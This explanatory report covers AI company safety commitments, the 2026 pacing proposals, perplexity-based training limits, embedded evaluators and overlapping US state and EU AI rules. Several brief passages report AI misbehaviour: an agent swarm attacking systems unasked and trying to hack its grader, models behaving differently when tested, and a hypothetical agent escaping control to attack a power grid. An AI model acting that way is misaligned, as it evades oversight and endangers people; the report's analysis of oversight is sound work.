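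*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero.

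These scores measure what companies disclose, which only partly reflects what they do. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights well but never discussed its defences, and could score highly by publishing a policy it ignores. Security teams have good reasons not to discuss their defences, so the 17 per cent probably exaggerates how much companies neglect security. Apple also signed a year after the first group. Wang and colleagues add that the commitments were often too vague to show what would satisfy them, and that nobody set up a way to monitor them. Two years later, the public still could not tell what many of the companies had done.

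The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would explain what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies signed later.

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or say what level of capability would make them pause. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul, so a low grade doesn't show a broken promise. But a company can hardly break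 a framework that doesn't say when it would pause. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months, but took six.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards its dangerous models need. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

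In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a stronger promise, part of its policy since 2023, to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

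Both companies in effect cited the payoffs of the one-round race, in which a power that holds back alone does worse than one that races. That reason may be sincere, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to plan around because the condition for loosening the rules is known in advance. But that condition is a rival's conduct, so if several companies adopted such clauses, a single reckless release could loosen all their policies at once.

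Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which let outsiders examine its reasoning. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI speeding up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Under a rubric based on disclosures, Anthropic would still have received credit for publishing the report.

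### The pacing proposals of 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

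*Pacing*, as Amodei uses the word, means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. He set out three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
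2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would take the first step too.

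Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but rivals who agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei had expected this problem, writing that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. Most of the competition experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

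The lawsuit may fail, but the risk of similar lawsuits makes promises less informative. A promise like "we will stop at this point if you will" would help a rival plan the most, but it is also the most likely to look like a cartel agreement, so a cautious lawyer would prefer a vague statement of support.

On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: model controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and leaves room for later federal legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism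 and police yourselves." The Accord sets out who should check whom more concretely than the 2023 commitments did, but a company that broke it would face embarrassment, not a legal penalty.

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps towards law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei added that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. He still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. His support for a law suggests that he doesn't expect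 voluntary promises to be enough, even though his company has made several.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes, who writes about education technology, considered this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that developers may pass once they judge themselves ready is closer to a checkpoint than a ceiling. Such a limit can still be useful if someone other than the developers decides when they are ready.

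Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It is one of the few costly steps in the whole episode. Much of the rest is endorsement, disclosure or access:

| Company | What it has endorsed | What it has done |
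|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Common limits among developers in democracies, coordination with rival governments, and a legal speed limit | Gave METR staff employee-like access from October 15; published figures on its own AI development |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access, and successive limits on capability | Paused work on its top models in September, by its own account; signed agreements with four assessors on November 16; published a record of its pretraining progress |
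| Google and Meta | The White House Accord | Let METR examine their best internal models in early 2026, months before the Accord |

The last row draws on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. Anthropic's figures appear in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

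### A limit based on prediction

A common limit needs a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of writing.

Language models read text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Before seeing the next token, the model gives every possible token a probability. Suppose it gave the two tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as if each token had been given 1/4. The model's perplexity is then 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options for each token. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity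 or loss, which here is about 1.39.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the log-perplexity of its models. The two middle columns below convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Where OpenAI's models stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
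| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Small differences in the score have thus accompanied large differences in ability. Pachocki thinks a new wave of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The industry would still have to choose the limit and the milestone.

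Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would not loosen as training methods improve, because perplexity measures the result of training. A more efficient method would bring a developer to the limit sooner. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes much the same point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks.

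The measure misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for solving problems well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

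The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan thinks developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. If the limit were 0.70, a developer that expected to reach 0.69 might stay above it by leaving some computer code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the danger would grow even if every developer kept the promise.

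Comparing developers is also difficult because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 1/4 chance. One reads the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1/2 chance, so its perplexity per token is 2, even though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring per character would solve this, but The Rupture Brief reports that each company also tests its models on its own private code, so their scores would still not be comparable. A published test would help only until copies of it ended up in the training data. An outsider trusted by all the companies could keep one secret text and run every model on it.

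Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so his view is close to Kaplan's. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would cover more of the danger than loss does, but they involve more judgement. Researchers already use loss for forecasting, so a company planning its next model could predict roughly when it will reach a given loss. It would be much harder to predict when evaluators will decide that a model has become too good at evading monitoring.

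### Evaluators inside the companies

Whichever measure they choose, rivals can't see each other's training runs. An evaluator inside a company could test each saved version of a model, check how much reinforcement learning had followed, and ask the engineers why the loss had suddenly worsened. The evaluator could tell the public whether the company was within its limit without revealing how it trains its models. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

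Until recently, most outside evaluators tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on how the company supervises the model, which nobody can learn by testing it. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

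Anthropic went first, and six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can demand redactions.

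The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much this right matters. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and describe most of what was missing. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who can't see it have to trust METR's choice among them.

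OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. In *Embedded Evaluators*, Apollo had argued for access equal to an employee's, and it is now one of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
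- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to test its monitoring systems again.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors, but points out that they get access only to selected material for set projects, which is less than the employee-like access Altman pledged on September 12. Two months after that clear promise, OpenAI had only partly kept it. The company presented the agreements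 as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker promise, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The evaluators' position is uncertain. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1bn in embedded evaluation over five years. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that is nowhere near enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR has few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

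Gyges wrote a month before METR's team moved in, and METR's blunt review in May suggests that social ties haven't made METR timid. The point about authority is harder to answer. Like a treaty's inspectors, an evaluator who reports a broken promise depends on somebody else to respond. A company that expected a bad report could end the arrangement first, though leaving would at least be a public warning.

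### What a good reputation can pay for

Amodei believes that responsible practices spread between AI companies partly because they attract employees. In the second pacing essay, he calls this a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

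This account comes from an interested party, but events lend it some support. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei, and OpenAI had four assessors under contract about two months later. Even CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and that the "top" is still far from adequate. Amodei concedes part of this. A company influences others most when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

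Critics also suspect that self-regulation mainly serves the companies. A firm that designs its own oversight can choose lenient evaluators and may persuade legislators that they needn't act. Gyges thinks Anthropic's plan is so weak that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Amodei's call for binding legislation is evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion. But a leading company may gain from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Still, a promise made out of self-interest can be reliable. It may even be easier to predict whether a company will keep such a promise than one made on principle, provided that outsiders can see what the company stands to gain.

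An invented example shows how reputation might lead a company to keep some promises but not others. Suppose that staff and customers would reward a responsible company with talent and business worth $500m. Letting evaluators in costs it $50m, so it does. Delaying its next model by six months would cost $300m if its rivals waited too, but $2bn if they carried on, because customers would leave. The company will therefore wait with its rivals but not alone, so the reliability of its promise to wait depends largely on how confident it is that they will keep theirs.

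Based on these figures, planners could expect companies to publish frameworks, release data and admit evaluators, but to revise any promise that meant falling behind. Anthropic's change of policy in February fits this pattern. OpenAI's pause in September fits less easily, since the company apparently accepted a disadvantage that its rivals did not share. The pause came in the same month as the public statements of support, when a reputation for caution may have been especially valuable, or OpenAI's leaders may have been worried about their models. Outsiders know of the pause mainly from OpenAI's statement, and it ended before OpenAI had signed its agreements with the four assessors, who might have confirmed how long it lasted and what it covered.

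## Do overlapping rules converge?

Regulators can now enforce some of these promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1m from any developer that fails to follow its own. In February, Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause training, but a developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has rules for the same models, so a developer that sells in all these places has to follow all of their rules.

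### Four sets of rules

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. All three define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

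| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| What developers disclose | Safety framework; a public report with each new model | The same | The same, but the framework only from 2028 | Framework and model report to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed |
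| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit, but the code usually expects outside evaluation |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
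| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The technology news site ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". Meta may have avoided some obligations it disliked, but it also knows less about what will satisfy the regulator.

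The American laws are alike because legislators copied each other. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10m for a first offence and $30m for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. The state then rewrote its law to match California's more closely and cut the penalties by 90%, so the rules converged partly by becoming weaker. OpenAI supports the resulting laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

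Lawyers describe the same three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as largely harmonised, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork". Small differences in wording give both views some support. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each risk-management task, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A short framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

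The penalties differ much more than the duties. For a developer with annual revenue of $20bn, the maximum penalty is $1m in California and $600m in the EU. Even when both rules apply, a planner can't assume that rivals will take them equally seriously.

The largest difference in duties is the audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not be paid based on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. These rules address some doubts about evaluators who depend on the companies they assess, although the developer still chooses the auditor. The audit covers whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could still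 get an excellent report.

The laws may also diverge again. In September 2026, New York's governor said that the state could add a requirement for an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in its state's law. The department must consider whether companies can tell before they start training that the law will apply to them. Legislators thus made predictability part of the procedure for changing the law, which is rare.

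### One incident, five offices

A hypothetical incident shows how the reporting rules fit together. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers at a large American developer discover that one of their AI agents has escaped its controls and attacked an electricity network in Portugal. The agent has destroyed several transformers, and two people are in hospital. The developer sells its models in all three states and has signed the EU code.

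| Due by | What the developer must do | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Warn a suitable authority, if anyone is still in imminent danger of death or serious injury | All three state laws |
| Wednesday 3 March | Send a first report to the EU's AI Office | EU code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Report to New York's AI office, and to the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois | 72 hours |
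| Tuesday 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Wednesday 31 March, then every four weeks | Update the AI Office until the incident is resolved | EU code |
| 60 days after resolution | Send the AI Office a final report | EU code |

The developer can meet all these deadlines by giving any urgent warning on Tuesday and sending everyone the same report by Wednesday. The states require little more than the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies. The EU code also requires the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the corrective actions, and an analysis of the cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The developer could add those details as it learned them.

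A report written in two days will probably contain mistakes. The state laws allow for this by letting developers amend their reports and by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading ones. Without those provisions, a developer might have to choose between reporting on time and reporting accurately.

New York and Illinois sometimes set stricter deadlines than the EU. If the agent had injured the same two people but had not affected the electricity network, the EU code would have allowed up to 15 days to report serious harm to health, and the shortest limit would have been the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The time limits also start at different points. California's starts when the incident is discovered, while Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has happened, so a cautious developer would count from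 its first serious suspicion.

The definitions of an incident differ as well. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the EU but none of the three states, which count such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of weights among the code's serious incidents. All three states require a report if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even if it does no harm, but the EU's definition depends mainly on harm or a security breach. To be sure of complying everywhere, the developer has to combine the shortest deadline with the widest definition, and no single law contains both.

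Companies that build products on the model may have to file their own reports. The EU has separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these are 15 days in general, 10 if the system may have caused a death, and 2 for widespread infringements. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) tries to align these reports with a common OECD framework, which would help suppliers that also sell outside Europe.

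Regulators could reduce the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### When two duties contradict each other

When rules differ only in how much they require, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. A report made within two days meets deadlines of two, three and 15 days, and an audit required in Illinois breaks no law in California. But if one government orders a company to hand over a document and another forbids it, the company can't obey both.

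Financial auditors in China have faced conflicting demands from two governments. From 2002, American law required an official body to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in China. Chinese authorities, citing secrecy and sovereignty, would not let the auditors open their files to the inspectors. The two governments reached a workable agreement only in August 2022, after Congress had threatened to expel the Chinese companies from American exchanges.

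Legislators writing AI laws have tried to prevent similar conflicts. All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with other laws. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. These clauses remove the most obvious contradiction between transparency and secrecy, but they may also let a developer withhold what readers most need to know.

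The clauses do not cover a demand from a foreign regulator. The European Commission has been able to require access to a general-purpose model since 2 August 2026, a month after the end of the June order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. If the United States issued another such order and the Commission asked to examine a model it covered, the developer would have to obtain an American licence, break one of the rules or perhaps withdraw the model from Europe.

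There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer facing two AI rules that conflict in this way, so current rules mostly add work without making compliance impossible. That could change quickly, because an export order can take effect in a day. The audit dispute suggests that governments may then need years to resolve a contradiction.

### How a standard gains legal force

Laws usually leave the technical details to standards. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants needs to know how to measure accuracy, which data to measure it on, and what records to keep.

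International AI standards come mainly from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A standard normally passes through four stages:

1. A national standards body or a committee proposes it, and the participating countries vote on whether to begin.
2. Experts write a draft and revise it until the committee broadly agrees.
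3. National bodies vote on the draft. It needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.
4. The committee deals with the remaining comments, holds a final vote if it has made technical changes, and publishes the standard.

Developing an international standard often takes about three years. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can dictate the result. In December 2023 the joint ISO and IEC committee published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The standard is voluntary, and certification doesn't prove that a particular product meets European law.

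European standards can also gain legal effect in another way. The European Commission asks two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that match the requirements of a law. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Turkey, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. CEN and CENELEC may adopt an international standard or write their own. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't.

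Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt each European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. This forces some convergence that the international system does not, because ISO and IEC members may decline to adopt an international standard.

Until a European standard exists, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that following the code brings a presumption of conformity, but the Act reserves that formal presumption for standards. A company that has signed the code has good reason to expect lenient treatment, but not quite the same legal protection as following a standard would give.

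In the American states, a standard can become binding on a developer once it commits to that standard in writing. Its framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and it must then comply with the framework. If a developer writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and does not, California could seek a penalty, even though the developer was never required to adopt that standard. A cautious developer might therefore promise only to "consider" standards, which would make its framework less informative.

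### A deadline that moved at the last minute

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by the end of April 2025. The work ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, including small drafting groups and permission to skip a final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so even on the accelerated schedule, companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

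In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until a set time after it had confirmed that adequate standards were available, with final dates in case that never happened. Legislators instead chose fixed dates of December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the Commission's version would have guaranteed them some time to read the standards before the duties began.

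Companies learned of the change very late. An article on the legal news site Mondaq reports that negotiators had been expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over product safety laws held them up. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the law on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Besides the delay, companies had to deal with new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

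Suppose a company can prepare for the original deadline for €4m, but must spend another €2m to match the eventual standards if legislators postpone the rules. Waiting costs €4m if the rules are postponed and €10m if the deadline holds, because of the rush and lost sales. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of a delay is above 75 per cent. In early 2026 a well-informed company might reasonably have waited.

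The delay could affect the next deadline too, because companies that waited in 2026 saved the money that others spent preparing on time. If more companies expect another delay in 2027, fewer will prepare, and legislators will find it harder to enforce the date. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

The AI Act's rules for frontier developers took effect on their original schedule. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The most predictable part of the Act therefore relied on a voluntary code, which experts wrote in about nine months, rather than on formal standards.

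### What the government institutes test together

Shared tests could bring the rules closer together even where the laws differ. Several governments have institutes that evaluate advanced AI, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

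The members have run several joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. They wanted to see how far their methods agreed, and found that small differences in method mattered. An exercise that finished in 2025 tested two models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders. Another exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

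This is useful groundwork, because two countries can't compare results if each gives a model a different number of attempts. But members do not have to accept each other's findings, whereas parties to the Chicago Convention must generally accept each other's aircraft certificates. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, they published their findings without approving or rejecting the model.

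There is also little to recognise at present, because none of the three state laws requires a model to pass a government test. A developer could cite a British test result in its California report or its European risk assessment, and officials might find it persuasive, but the developer would still have to meet its obligations in each place. The AI Act does allow foreign bodies to certify some high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. Governments could adopt a similar arrangement for general-purpose models if they ever began to license them.

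### Could Washington override the states?

The American state laws could also disappear. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can make officials hesitate to enforce one.

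In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, an AI developer, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer, but Trump would still have to sign it.

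California, New York and Illinois let developers satisfy state incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent and that state officials have designated. Illinois also requires that the federal rules mandate independent audits. If Congress adopted 72-hour reporting without audits and left the state laws in place, a developer might be able to use the federal system for California and New York but not for Illinois. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed to treat developers as compliant with its safety requirements if they agreed to be bound by the EU's.

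The risk of preparing early varies by duty. A team that can report an incident within two days will remain useful under almost any likely law, because the EU requires such reporting anyway. Preparing for Illinois's audits is riskier. They begin in January 2028, so Congress has all of 2027 to override them, and a developer that hires auditors early may not need them. New York, meanwhile, is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for developers and set up an enforcement team in November.

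### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

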